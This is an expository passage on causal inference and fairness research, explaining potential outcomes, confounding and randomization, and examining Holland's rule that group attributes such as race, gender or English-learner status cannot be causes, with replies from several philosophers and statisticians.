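# Group membership as a non-manipulable treatment, and causal claims about unfairness

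## Units, treatments and potential outcomes

Causal inference is the branch of statistics that studies the effect of one thing on another, such as whether a drug shortens an illness or a training program raises earnings. Research on fairness depends on it too, since anyone who says that a test, an employer or a court treats people worse because of their gender, race or language is making a causal claim. Some statisticians object that such claims have no clear meaning, because nobody can give a person a different race or first language the way a doctor gives a patient a drug. The objection and the replies to it use a small set of terms, most of which come from the theory of experiments.

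### What "because" can mean

An English learner is a student whom a school has classified as still learning English. Someone who says that English learners score lower on a mathematics question because they are English learners may mean only that the averages differ. Averages do differ on whole tests, such as the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which the US government gives to samples of students across the country. The Florida Department of Education's *2024 National Assessment of Educational Progress Grade 4 Mathematics Results* gives national averages of 216 for English learners in public schools and 241 for other students, on a scale from 0 to 500. This 25-point difference is a *group gap*, a difference between two groups' average outcomes with no claim about its cause. For comparison, the bottom of the "Basic" level is 35 points below the bottom of "Proficient".

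A stronger reading is that being an English learner lowered these students' scores, so that they would have scored higher had they not been English learners. This is a claim about an *effect* of group membership, and the gap alone cannot establish it because English learners may also differ from their classmates in family income, schooling and other ways. If income accounted for the whole difference, the 25-point gap could exist even if English-learner status had no effect.

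The claim may also be that a test question is unfair. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (Suk and Lyu, 2026) discusses a question from New York State's 2019 algebra exam that students could solve only if they knew that a bicycle has two wheels and a tricycle three. One student might be able to do the algebra but not know the word "tricycle". Another might know the word but have learned little algebra because she could not follow her teacher's English. Being an English learner may have led both to get the question wrong, but only the first got it wrong because of something the examiners did not intend to measure. *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (Suk, 2026) treats an effect on the answer as permissible if it runs through ability and as an *unfair effect* if it is direct.

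Suk says that drawing that line requires a normative argument about what the test is for. The line did not come from statistics, and someone judging the school instead of the question might well think the lost algebra was the worse injustice.

### Potential outcomes

The standard way to state an effect precisely goes back to Jerzy Neyman's 1923 work on randomized experiments, and Donald Rubin extended that work in 1974 to studies without random assignment (Wang, Richardson and Robins 2025, *Causal Inference*). *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland 1986) set out a simplified version, which is where the argument about group membership usually starts.

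Rubin (2008), in *For objective causal inference, design trumps analysis*, lists three basic concepts. A *unit* is the person or thing that a treatment acts on at a given time, so the same student in September and in June is two units. A *treatment* is a condition that the unit could have been exposed to or not. Holland uses "cause" and "treatment" interchangeably, and insists that a cause has an effect only relative to some alternative, so "the effect of tutoring" is incomplete without saying what the student would have done instead. A *potential outcome* is the result a unit would show under a given treatment, whether or not it received that treatment.

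Write u for the unit, t for the treatment and c for the alternative (c for "control"). Then Y_t(u) is the outcome that u would show under t, and Y_c(u) is the outcome that u would show under c. The individual effect is the difference:

Y_t(u) − Y_c(u)

Here are four invented students and their scores on a mathematics test, with and without a term of tutoring.

| Student | Score with tutoring, Y_t(u) | Score without tutoring, Y_c(u) | Individual effect |
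|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| Ben | 75 | 75 | 0 |
| Carla | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| Dan | 65 | 55 | 10 |
| Average | 77.5 | 70 | 7.5 |

Tutoring does nothing for Ben and adds ten points for everyone else, so the *average effect* is 7.5 points. Averaging the last column gives this number, and so does subtracting the average score without tutoring from the average score with tutoring. This equality makes research possible because a researcher can estimate those two average scores from different people.

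No researcher ever has this complete table, which Rubin calls "the science", because only half of it can be observed. Ana either has tutoring this term or she doesn't, and the other score in her row stays unknown. Holland named this the *fundamental problem of causal inference*. His example is a fourth grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic program. Giving her the standard program the following year would not reveal the missing outcome, because she would be a year older and would already have learned the arithmetic. People who feel that they see both outcomes of a light switch, one after the other, are also assuming that nothing else about the room changed between the two flicks.

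We also assume that every cell in the table holds one definite number. Hernán and Robins (2024), in *Causal Inference*, describe two ways this can fail. One student's score may depend on whether another had tutoring, perhaps because they do their homework together. The treatment may also come in several versions. In their example, if a heart transplant patient would live under one surgeon and die under another, "the outcome with a transplant" is undefined until we specify the surgeon. Likewise, if Ana would score 80 with a good tutor and 72 with a bored one, we can't fill in her first cell without specifying the tutor.

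Individual effects can also differ a good deal from their average. Hernán and Robins invent a family of 20 Greek gods, in which ten would die if everyone had a transplant and ten would die if no one did. The average effect is zero, yet the operation would kill six of them and save six others. Holland recounts a 1935 dispute over this between Neyman and the statistician Ronald Fisher. Fisher wanted to test whether a treatment had no effect on any plot of land. Neyman cared about the average over the whole field, and thought the question about single plots "uninteresting and academic". That question matters more when the units are people, since an average effect of zero is compatible with harm to some members of a group and favors to others.

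### Confounders and randomization

The conclusions a researcher can draw from half a table depend on how each student ended up with or without tutoring. Suppose the teacher picks Ana and Dan, the two who would do worst without it. They score 80 and 65, an average of 72.5. Ben and Carla, without tutoring, score 75 and 80, an average of 77.5. The tutored pair's average is five points lower, although tutoring raised each of their scores by ten points.

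Without tutoring, Ana and Dan would have averaged 62.5, which is 15 points below the other two. The observed difference of −5 is the sum of this −15 gap and the +10 effect of tutoring on the tutored students. Holland calls the observed difference the "prima facie" causal effect, and it equals the true average effect only under further assumptions. Earlier attainment in mathematics biased the comparison here because it influenced both the teacher's choice and the test score. A variable that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome is a *confounder*.

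Comparisons in real data can be just as misleading. In *A First Course in Causal Inference*, Ding (2023) reanalyzes a well-known data set on a job-training program. Without adjustment, the trainees earned about 8,506 dollars less on average than the non-trainees. After adjustment for background variables, the estimated effect of training is a gain of about 1,068 dollars. Adjustment means comparing trainees with non-trainees who have the same background, then averaging those comparisons over the population. It works only if the data include all the confounders that matter, and the adjusted estimate has a standard error of 554 dollars, so it is still quite uncertain.

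*Randomization* removes the need to know the confounders. If the teacher draws lots for two tutoring places among four students, six draws are possible, and the differences between the tutored and untutored pairs would be 10, 20, −5, 20, −5 and 5. Their average is 7.5, the true average effect, though no single draw gives that number and two have the wrong sign. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About Causal Inference*, a guide from a network of researchers who run experiments on politics and government, explains that random assignment does not guarantee that the two groups are alike, only that the estimate is right on average over repeated draws. With thousands of students, a single draw will usually give a difference close to the true effect.

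### Mediators, diagrams and the do-operator

A *mediator* is a variable through which a cause affects an outcome. If tutoring leads Ana to practice more, and the practice raises her score, practice is a mediator. Researchers adjust for confounders to remove the distortion they cause, so they have to tell confounders from mediators. Adjusting for a mediator would remove part of the effect they want to measure.

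The same variable could be a confounder or a mediator. *K-12 Education*, a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, found that among English learners, overcrowded classrooms were associated with lower reading and mathematics scores and slower progress toward English proficiency. Crowding would be a confounder if it slows children's English, so that they stay in the English-learner category for longer, and separately harms their mathematics. It would be a mediator if schools put children in crowded classes once they have classified them as English learners. GAO's regressions measure associations, which are consistent with both explanations.

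A *causal diagram* makes such assumptions visible. It has a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to whatever it directly affects, with no loops, and leaving out an arrow amounts to assuming that there is no direct effect. For the bicycle question, a simplified version of Suk and Lyu's assumptions looks like this:

- English-learner status → algebra ability → answer
- English-learner status → answer
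- immigration status → English-learner status, and immigration status → answer

Ability is a mediator and immigration status is a confounder. Suk and Lyu also include socio-economic status, which affects both ability and the answer and so makes the two routes harder to separate. All three lines contribute to the group gap. The top two make up the effect of English-learner status, and the direct arrow in the middle is the unfair effect by Suk's standard. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) generalizes this division by splitting an observed difference between groups into a causal and a spurious part, and the causal part into direct and indirect effects.

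The *do-operator*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, distinguishes setting a variable to some value from finding it at that value. In the class where the teacher chose, the average score given tutoring, E(Y | tutoring), is 72.5, because only Ana and Dan had it. The average if all four were given tutoring, E(Y | do(tutoring)), is 77.5. The students who weren't tutored average 77.5, but the class average would be 70 if nobody were tutored. Tutoring therefore looks harmful in the observed scores, even though tutoring everyone would give an average 7.5 points higher than tutoring no one. On the diagram, "do" means erasing every arrow that points into the variable and fixing its value. Setting one variable independently of its usual causes in this way is called an *intervention*.

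### The same table with new column headings

Suppose Ben and Carla are native speakers of English and Ana and Dan are not. We can reuse the layout of the tutoring table with new headings, and fill in a score for each student given their actual language status.

| Student | Score as a native speaker | Score as not a native speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | ? | 70 |
| Ben | 75 | ? |
| Carla | 90 | ? |
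| Dan | ? | 55 |

The group gap is 82.5 minus 62.5, or 20 points, all from observed scores. The problem is the question marks. When the heading was "with tutoring", Ana's missing score was unknown but clearly defined as the score she would get if she went to the sessions. The school could have arranged for her to go.

Ana's score "as a native speaker" could mean several things. It could be her score if she had a native speaker's vocabulary on the day of the test and were otherwise unchanged, or her score if her parents had spoken English to her from birth and she had understood every mathematics lesson since kindergarten. It could also be the score of a girl who grew up in an English-speaking family in another town, though it is doubtful that this girl would be Ana. These would probably be three different numbers, and the heading does not specify which belongs in the cell. The transplant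 was ambiguous in a similar way, but naming the surgeon could resolve it. Here, some of the versions seem to replace the student with someone else. EGAP raises the same difficulty about the claim that Peter got the job because he is a man, where the imagined alternative changes Peter himself as well as his situation. Suk and Lyu call the question of how a female test-taker would have done as a male "conceptually ambiguous".

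Researchers cannot randomly assign a child's first language. They can write do(native speaker) as easily as do(tutoring), but the expression has a meaning only if some intervention corresponds to it. Wang and colleagues note that structural equation models, in which Pearl's do-operator is normally used, typically assume that such an intervention exists for every variable. It is less clear that English-learner status is non-manipulable, because a school assigns it and can take it away.

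Holland held that race and gender are *attributes*, properties that a unit has rather than things that happen to it, and that an attribute cannot be a cause at all. This objection is stricter than a complaint that the treatment is ambiguous.

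## Holland's rule that there is no causation without manipulation

The stricter objection rests on the motto "no causation without manipulation", which Holland made up with Rubin and included in his 1986 article. He wrote more fully in the same article that "causes are only those things that could, in principle, be treatments in experiments". Holland said he was putting his position as bluntly and contentiously as possible, and it is easy to read more into it than he wrote.

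### What the rule requires

Under Holland's rule, each unit must be "potentially exposable" to every treatment being compared. Tutoring meets this requirement. In Holland's own examples, the schooling a student receives can be a cause of the student's test score, but the student's race or gender cannot.

Holland writes S(u) for the treatment that unit u received and A(u) for a property of u. The two look alike in a spreadsheet, where one column might contain "tutored" or "not tutored" and another "female" or "male", and software can compute a difference in average scores for either. The distinction comes from an assumption that isn't in the data, namely that the same unit could have had a different value of S but not of A.

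A treatment gives every unit, such as a student, two potential outcomes. But for an attribute with values a and b, Holland defines Y_a(u) only for units with a, and Y_b(u) only for units with b. No unit has both values, so Y_a(u) − Y_b(u) is undefined for every unit. We can still compute the group gap, E(Y | A = a) − E(Y | A = b), but it is an association.

Under Holland's rule, the effect of race or gender is undefined, which is different from being zero. Holland uses "cause" for any treatment whose effect someone might measure, even one that turns out to do nothing, so a useless drug is a cause with a null effect. We get that zero by subtracting one potential outcome from another. Holland argues that there are no such outcomes to subtract for gender, so "gender has no effect on exam scores" is as faulty as "gender raises exam scores".

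The words "in principle" also matter. Nobody would randomly assign children to a year without school, but we know what such an experiment would be, and for Holland that is enough. He held that "cause" means the same thing in an experiment and in an *observational study*, where researchers record treatments they did not assign, and that the two differ in how much control the researcher has. Some people who cite him have missed this. Elwert, in *Causation and Manipulation III*, complains about population scientists who deny that marriage or divorce can be a cause because no experimenter controls who marries, although that obstacle is only practical.

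Holland did not say exactly what "manipulable" means, as *Causal agnosticism about race* points out. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, the philosopher James Woodward suggests that Holland and Rubin object to supposed causes, such as race and gender, for which we lack any clear idea of what manipulating them would involve. He contrasts these with the moon's gravity, which causes the tides. There may be no physically possible way to change the moon's pull without also disturbing the tides by some other route, but we understand what changing it would mean and can use Newton's theory to work out what would follow.

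### Three explanations of a good exam result

Holland tests the rule on three sentences: "She did well on the exam because she is a woman", "She did well on the exam because she studied for it", and "She did well on the exam because she was coached by her teacher".

The sentence about coaching is easy to classify. Her teacher could have chosen not to coach her, and the sentence means that she would then have done less well. This may be false, but it is a causal claim because it compares two potential outcomes for one person.

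Being a woman, on the other hand, is an attribute. Holland argues that a unit's attribute cannot change without making it a different unit, so the woman has no second outcome to compare with the first. He says the sentence can mean only that women did better on the exam than men "in some sense".

This is an odd translation, since the original sentence is about one woman and the translation doesn't mention her. The translation would be just as true if she had failed. Holland grants that all three sentences are understandable English, and only denies that "because" means the same thing in each. The philosopher Clark Glymour, in a published comment on the article that *Causation and Manipulation IV* quotes, was less willing to correct ordinary speech. If people talk in a way that doesn't fit a philosophical analysis and still "seem to understand each other well enough", he thought that fact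 deserved attention. A resentful classmate who says that she did well because she is a woman probably means that the examiner favors women, which is a claim about the examiner's conduct, and that conduct could have been different.

Studying falls in between, because she chose to do it. Holland doubts that we could expose a person to studying in any verifiable sense. Preventing her from studying would be doing something to her, as the coach did. Defining studying as a number of hours with her "nose in book" would, he thinks, just give us another attribute to measure. He calls the case "problematical and not easily resolved", and adds that the voluntary nature of much human activity causes the same difficulty elsewhere.

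Later in the article he seems less troubled. To illustrate a causal diagram, he imagines researchers who encourage some students to study and then record which of them do. Encouragement is one cause in this diagram and studying is another, with its own arrow to the test score. If that is legitimate, a voluntary act can be a cause as long as something outside the person could have changed her decision. Elwert asks for little more than this when he requires "a little speck of indifference" in the case of marriage.

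Holland finds a similar uncertainty in the dispute over smoking. In 1957 Fisher suggested that smokers might differ genetically from non-smokers, and that lung cancer might be related to these differences rather than to smoking itself. One reply was that cancer rates rose with the amount people smoked and were lower among those who had stopped. Holland reads this as an argument that smoking is a cause rather than a mark of a genetic attribute, since people can change how much they smoke or quit.

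But Fisher's suggestion doesn't depend on smoking being an attribute. Someone could agree that people can stop smoking and still suspect that genes explain the cancer. The effect of smoking is then well defined, and genes are a confounder. Better data can help answer the objection that the data are misleading, but not the objection that the question has no answer.

### How much the rule excludes

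Race and gender are the best-known of the many variables the rule excludes. Holland criticizes Saris and Stronkhorst (1984) for hypothesizing that scholastic achievement affects the choice of secondary school. He finds it "difficult to conceive" of achievement as a treatment in an experiment, so he counts it as an attribute.

Marcellesi (2013), in *Is race a cause?*, takes this example as evidence against the rule. How well a child does in primary school helps determine which secondary schools admit her, so he concludes that achievement is a cause that Holland's framework cannot handle. A defender of the rule could answer that admissions offices respond to a transcript, which is easy to imagine changing. This answer saves the rule by replacing achievement with the transcript, and it doesn't cover the child who picks a demanding school because she is good at mathematics.

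Holland applies the same restriction to causal diagrams. He calls an arrow from an attribute to an outcome "meaningless" and complains that the literature on causal models has not separated meaningful arrows from meaningless ones. He would write the attribute at the left of the diagram, to show that it comes first in time, and draw no arrow from it.

This would remove the arrow from algebra ability to the answer in the diagram for the bicycle question, whatever we decide about English-learner status, because algebra ability looks very much like scholastic achievement. We would then lose the route to a wrong answer that Suk treats as permissible, and with it the contrast that makes the direct route unfair.

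Holland's rule would even require rewording the definition of a confounder. Earlier attainment in mathematics was the confounder in the tutoring example, but under the rule attainment can't affect anything. Holland can still adjust for it, since adjusting for a variable doesn't require it to be a cause. He also allows race in causal studies as something that may alter the effect of a treatment.

### Where the rule came from

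John Stuart Mill linked causation to experiment long before Holland did, writing in 1843 that observation without experiment cannot prove causation. But Mill's claim was about proof. Holland notes that Mill, like David Hume, allowed any phenomenon to be a cause, whereas Holland's own rule restricts what can be a cause.

The online methods notes *Causes* cite both Holland's article and Rubin's 1975 paper "Bayesian Inference for Causality" as sources for the maxim. Rubin's paper came eleven years before Holland's famous statement.

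Another source of the rule is the debate over heredity and IQ. In 1978 the statistician Oscar Kempthorne attacked the idea that data analysis alone could establish causes in that area. He called it "plainly ludicrous" to think one could establish the effects of an intervention that does not occur in the data. His position is stricter than Holland's, which accepts an experiment that we can only imagine.

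Holland also quotes him as saying that it is "epistemological nonsense" to talk about one trait of an individual causing another. Holland calls this a somewhat stronger version of his own point. Taken literally, this statement would stop us from saying that poor eyesight makes a child a slow reader, even though we could test that claim by giving the child glasses.

Kempthorne used this kind of argument against people who explained test scores by race, dismissing racial-genetic differences in mental ability as "idle speculation" at best. Today the argument is just as awkward for economists who study discrimination, since, as Marcellesi notes, they routinely treat race as a cause of earnings.

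Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell gave a looser version in their 1979 textbook on experimental design. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes them as saying causation implies that "by varying one factor I can make another vary". They called this the "paradigmatic" causal claim, which allows for less typical ones.

Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) make the exception explicit in the successor to their book, *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*. They write that a person's biological sex cannot be a cause in an experiment, because nobody can deliberately vary it to see what happens, but that only experimental causes have to be manipulable. Their example is phenylketonuria, an inherited disease in which phenylalanine builds up and damages the brain unless the child starts a restricted diet early. They count both the genetic defect and the diet as causes of how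 the child develops, though only the diet can be directly manipulated. The diet is easier to study, because researchers can assign it at random, and it is also the remedy. But medical researchers discovered the treatment after finding the biological defect, not by trying out diets.

Holland returned to the subject in *Causation and Race* (2003), arguing that it is a mistake to interpret race coefficients from regressions as causal effects. *Causes* quotes his statement that causes are "experiences that units undergo and not attributes that they possess". Marcellesi quotes his remark that, as a White person, he would find it "close to ridiculous" to ask what would have happened to him had he been Black. Holland also thought that calculations treating race as a cause obscure the topics of discrimination and bias, and so help no one.

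In other ways the later paper is milder. Holland writes that there is "no cut-and-dried rule" for deciding which variables are causal, and the abstract denies that race is a causal variable "in a very important sense of the word", which allows for other senses. The test also changed slightly. In 1986 Holland counted only possible treatments as causes, but the 2003 version, as Marcellesi quotes it, is that a variable is causal if it could be a treatment. Strictly, this implies nothing about variables that couldn't be treatments. Marcellesi points this out but assumes that Holland still meant the stronger condition, and notes that he applies it to race without hesitation.

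### How strong a claim it is

People who cite the motto may be making different claims. The most ambitious is that causation by its nature requires manipulability, so something that could not be a treatment does not cause anything. Some philosophers have defended theories of this kind. Peter Menzies and Huw Price, for example, proposed in 1993 that one event causes another if and only if bringing about the first would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about the second. They then have to explain how friction between continental plates, which no one can manipulate, can cause an earthquake. They answer that the plates resemble models that seismologists can manipulate. Woodward replies that the resemblance has to be causal, so the theory presupposes the notion it was meant to explain.

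Holland's bluntest statements fit this ambitious reading, especially his claim that attributes are "never causes", and so does Kempthorne's remark about traits. The National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) attributes a similar position to the statistician David Freedman, that race cannot be said to have a causal effect because it cannot be manipulated. But Holland introduces his restriction by noting that Aristotle distinguished several kinds of cause, and he says he is concerned only with the *efficient* cause, or what makes a thing happen. Woodward observes that statisticians have generally tried to clarify what causal claims mean, not to reduce causation to manipulation. It would therefore be unwise to rest a theory of all causation on Holland's article.

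The text better supports a more modest claim, that an effect is well defined only if both potential outcomes are. Holland calls the motto "a simple consequence" of the structure of his model, and this is the consequence he draws. This claim concerns what can go into the formula Y_t(u) − Y_c(u), and someone could accept it while believing that the formula doesn't cover every cause.

Imbens and Rubin develop this version in *Causality*, a 2010 draft chapter of their textbook. They call "she has long hair because she is a girl" ill-formulated as a causal statement because nobody has said what action would have made her a boy. Surgery or hormone treatment at various ages would count, and the effect would probably depend on which we chose. They treat being well defined as a matter of degree. "My headache went away because I took an aspirin" is clear, while "she got a good job because she went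 to college" is less clear, since without college she might have joined the army or an artists' colony.

Imbens and Rubin also allow causal claims about race. Changing the ethnicity on a job applicant's résumé defines one causal effect, and changing the chromosomes for skin color at conception defines another. If race is defined as skin color alone, they accept an imaginary pill that alters it, and they note that heart transplants did not exist two hundred years ago either. Rubin, who coined the motto with Holland, thus came to treat a claim about race as incomplete until the speaker specifies an intervention, which is very different from saying that attributes are never causes.

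A variable can also be easy to manipulate and still lack a well-defined effect. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* discusses total cholesterol, which combines a harmful kind with a kind usually thought protective. A doctor can change the total, but the effect of raising it is ambiguous until we know which kind has gone up. This problem has nothing to do with attributes or personal identity, and it would remain even in data with no confounding.

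Marcellesi accepts that a causal effect needs two potential outcomes, but he sees no reason why this requires an experiment. On his view, there only has to be a possible state in which the unit lacks the supposed cause, whether or not an experiment could bring it about. His slogan is "No causation without counterfactual states". Holland himself wrote in 2003 that attributes do not lend themselves to "plausible states of counterfactuality", which comes close to the same criterion. If Marcellesi is right, describing an experiment is a good way to specify the missing outcome, but not the only one. Pearl rejects Holland's rule altogether.

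The weakest version of the motto is advice to say which experiment you have in mind. In *The Role of the Manipulability Theory in Clarifying Causal Claims*, a supplement to his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Woodward applies this advice to the claim that being female causes a person to face discrimination in hiring or pay. One experiment would change the applicant's sex and leave her qualifications alone. Another would change what the employer believes about her sex. A third would change laws and customs to eliminate biased practices, then test whether the gap between men and women shrank. These experiments could easily have different results, so Woodward treats them as tests of different claims. He attributes the third interpretation to Holland but sees no reason to think it the only legitimate one.

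Woodward (2026), in *Race as a Cause*, still takes roughly this view. He argues that when nobody can manipulate a property, this is often a sign that causal claims about it are unclear, and that researchers can often replace them with claims about other variables that better express what they mean. Because he says only "often", his recommendation has to be applied case by case, and a particular claim about race may be clear enough as it stands.

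We can also ask for too much detail. Greiner, in *Causation and Manipulation*, points out that nearly everyone accepts that smoking causes lung cancer, although hardly anyone has specified the manipulation that would make people smoke. He thinks we are fairly sure that the choice of manipulation wouldn't matter, because smokers would get cancer at a higher rate however they came to start. That is a good reason not to insist on the detail for smoking, but it doesn't apply to Ana's score "as a native speaker", which probably does depend on which manipulation we have in mind.

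## Why a group attribute cannot be assigned to a person

People may have four different reasons for saying that nobody could assign a race or a gender to a person. First, a person of another race might be somebody else. Second, race might be unable to change without much else changing too. Third, "had she been male" might describe several different changes, each with its own result. Fourth, if a person's sex dates from conception, almost everything a researcher can measure about her comes later, which makes it hard to know what to adjust for. Authors often don't separate these arguments, but a good answer to one can leave the others unanswered.

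### Identity

Holland's own reason was that an attribute cannot change without making the unit a different unit. But Ana becomes a different unit merely by getting older, so the argument needs a stronger claim, that this person at this time could not have belonged to the other group. Marcellesi sets it out for race in that form:

1. Race is a necessary property of units, meaning one that they could not have lacked.
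2. So a unit of one race could not have been of another race.
3. So no sentence that begins "had this unit been of another race" can be true, except vacuously.
4. So the individual effect of race is undefined.
5. Every cause has a defined individual effect.

The conclusion is that race is not a cause.

By a common convention in logic, a conditional with an impossible condition is "vacuously" true, whatever follows it. "Had seven been an even number, Ana would have passed" and "had seven been an even number, Ana would have failed" are then both true. Such sentences cannot supply the one definite score that the formula for an individual effect requires.

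Steps 2 to 4 follow from premise 1 and the definition of an individual effect, so the argument depends on premises 1 and 5, both of which Marcellesi rejects.

His example of scholastic achievement is an argument against premise 5. He adds that some methods, including Charles Ragin's qualitative comparative analysis, do not define effects by counterfactuals. Daniel, De Stavola and Vansteelandt (2017), in *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, defend the potential-outcomes approach but make a similar concession. They think it would be very strange to deny that race or sex can cause a disease, but that putting a number on the effect, such as saying that an exposure multiplies the risk by 1.2, takes more care.

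This seems right, though giving up premise 5 would only let us use the word "cause". Steps 1 to 4 would still leave undefined how much of a wage gap race accounts for.

Premise 1 therefore matters more. Marcellesi says its defenders derive it entirely from Holland's rule. They argue that race could not be a treatment in an experiment, so it is an attribute, and therefore a necessary property. He first objects that a state of affairs can be possible even if no experiment could produce it. The derivation also has a gap. Holland counts scholastic achievement as an attribute, yet nobody thinks Ana had to get the primary school marks she got. A variable can fail Holland's test without being necessary, so premise 1 needs other support.

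Marcellesi's second objection is that an experiment on race seems possible. He treats a person's race as a function of biological and environmental factors, r = f(b, e), where the two can be weighted in any way. Experimenters would randomly assign values of b and e to embryos thirty days after conception, setting the biological factors by genetic engineering and the environmental ones by swapping embryos between mothers. The experiment would be monstrous and is presumably beyond present technology, but Holland's rule explicitly allows for both obstacles. Marcellesi finds no contradiction in the experiment and no law of nature it would break. Starting with an existing embryo also helps with the worry about identity, since the same embryo would develop under either assignment.

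He concedes in a footnote that the experiment fails on one concept of race. If someone's race depends on who their biological parents are, swapping embryos would not assign race, because it changes who raises a child but not the child's ancestors. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that nobody could have had different biological parents. Together, these two ideas make premise 1 look secure.

Marcellesi asks why economists or epidemiologists should use a concept of race based on ancestry. But according to *Which Effect of Race?* (Leavitt 2026), nearly all accounts of race and ethnicity base membership on descent, whether they ground it in biology or in social convention.

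Leavitt adds that the descent may be actual or presumed. Everyone who met a child with engineered looks and a matching family would presume that she had the ancestry she appeared to have, so the experiment could assign presumed descent, though not actual descent. Employers and police officers rarely have anything but presumed descent to go on. Premise 1 is therefore easiest to defend when race is defined by actual descent, which has little to do with how strangers treat people.

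The identity argument is even weaker for language. If an English-speaking family had adopted Ana at birth, she would have been the same child with a different first language.

Some critics reject the whole approach because they think it mistakes what race is. Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, associate talk of "immutable characteristics" with essentialism, the view that a race has some fixed underlying nature. *Racism Counterfactuals in Health Research* reports the same criticism from the health literature. The criticism may fit some people who call race immutable, but the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann, who holds that race is socially constructed, also concludes that "race cannot be conceptualized as an isolated treatment" (quoted in Leavitt). She objects to treating race as isolated, and that objection would remain even if everyone agreed that a person could have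 been of another race.

### Independence

Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, argues that what matters is whether a person's group can vary while their other properties stay the same, not whether they would still be the same person. If it could, we would be able to find out whether race made the difference to an outcome, even if the altered person were someone new. Drug trials already compare different people, those who take the drug and those who take the placebo, and the comparison is informative because the two groups are otherwise alike.

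If changing someone's group meant changing everything about them, we could not distinguish "she lost the job because she is a woman" from "her being a woman was a sign that she would lose it". Weinberger claims that without some independent variation we lose the usual way of telling a cause from mere evidence, though he does not claim that every cause must be manipulable.

Independence allows other things to change, as long as they change as a result of the treatment. A drug that cures an infection also lowers the patient's temperature, which does not spoil the trial because the drug causes the drop. The experimenter only has to avoid changing the temperature in some other way, such as by opening a window. To apply this to race, we would have to sort a person's neighborhood, accent and schooling into effects of race, parts of race and things that merely go with it. *Modeling Discrimination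 with Causal Abstraction* (2025) raises the worry that there may be no robust boundary between what constitutes race, which a test of discrimination should vary, and what is distinct from race, which it should hold fixed.

Sometimes a person's group attribute cannot, as a matter of logic, be changed on its own. Weinberger discusses a legal dispute, taken from Dembroff, Kohler-Hausmann and Sugarman, about a firm that fires a man for being married to a man. Whether the firm would have fired him had he been a woman depends on what else changes. If the spouse is still a man, the marriage is no longer same-sex and the employee keeps the job, but if the marriage is still same-sex, the spouse must be a woman and the employee loses the job. Any two of the employee's sex, the spouse's sex and the type of marriage determine the third, so no experiment could change the employee's sex and leave the other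 two alone. Someone has to decide which to hold fixed, and Weinberger thinks the decision depends on whether sexual orientation is part of the social category of sex and on why the law protects people from sex discrimination.

More often, the list of things to change has no clear end. After the first presidential debate of 2016, some academics commissioned a play in which a man performed Hillary Clinton's part and a woman performed Donald Trump's, copying their words and gestures. Many in the audience reacted more negatively to the male "Clinton" than they had to Clinton herself, and some wondered why he smiled so much. One could read this as evidence that viewers of the real debate had not held Clinton's gender against her.

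But people may interpret the same smile differently on a man and on a woman. A fairer test might have the actor smile less, and then perhaps adjust his posture, voice and clothes. As the changes accumulate, the test becomes less about how viewers would have treated Clinton had she been a man and more about how they treat male politicians, which is only a comparison between groups. Weinberger concludes that in the extreme case the claim about Clinton has no clear causal interpretation. He does not think this happens everywhere. An employer who has seen only a résumé knows very little about the applicant, so an experimenter can change the few details that suggest race. On this view, independence depends on the setting as well as the attribute.

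Leavitt questions the requirement itself. He considers a prosecutor who reads an arrest file and decides whether to file charges. The file gives the arrestee's race, the place of arrest and any prior record. Leavitt defines the effect on the prosecutor, who could have read either of two files, so nobody's race has to change. If y is the prosecutor's response, the effect is

y(1, v) − y(0, v′)

where 1 and 0 stand for Black and White, and v and v′ are the other contents of the two files. Most researchers make v and v′ identical, but the difference is just as well defined when they are not.

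Whether we hold the place of arrest fixed can greatly change the effect we attribute to race. Suppose that 60 out of 100 prosecutors would charge someone arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn, and that 40 out of 100 would charge someone arrested on Manhattan's rich and largely White Upper East Side, whatever the person's race. If we hold the place fixed, the effect of race is zero. Suppose also that four-fifths of Black arrestees and one-fifth of White arrestees are arrested in Brownsville, and the rest on the Upper East Side. If we let the place vary with race, 56 percent of Black arrestees and 44 percent of White arrestees face charges, a difference of 12 percentage points.

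These prosecutors ignore race completely, so a critic will say that the 12 points are an effect of place. Leavitt replies that on some accounts of race, a link to neighborhoods like Brownsville is part of what the category "Black" is, so a contrast that removes the link is not about the category as it exists in society. The contrasts with and without the link are both differences between potential outcomes. An effect therefore doesn't have to be an all-else-equal contrast, but researchers must choose which contrast to study, and they cannot settle that choice with their data. In data from a Spanish-language campaign experiment, Leavitt could not distinguish the effect of a candidate's being Hispanic on Hispanic voters from zero when he held the candidates' other traits equal. When he let those traits vary with ethnicity, he found that the voters preferred Hispanic candidates.

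Leavitt's method requires that either race can be combined with any set of other features. It is easy to imagine a White man arrested in Brownsville, though he may be atypical. But the employee's sex, the spouse's sex and the type of marriage cannot all vary independently, because any two of them determine the third. Leavitt's method does not help there unless we drop one of them from the list.

### Ambiguity

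Even if we settle the questions about identity and independence, we still have to say what change we are imagining. Daniel and colleagues consider the claim that a group of Caucasians would have had a 20 percent lower risk of some disease "had they been Afro-Caribbean". This leaves open whether they would have been Afro-Caribbean from conception, whether their genes would have been drawn at random from those found among Afro-Caribbeans, and who would have brought them up. Daniel and colleagues say the claim is meaningful only if its readers have roughly the same answers in mind. Weinberger similarly argues that the difficulty with many variables called non-manipulable is that there are too many possible interventions, rather than none.

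The assumption at risk here is *consistency*, which connects the data to the potential outcomes. It says that if unit u in fact received treatment t, then the outcome we observe for u is the potential outcome under t:

if T(u) = t, then Y(u) = Y_t(u)

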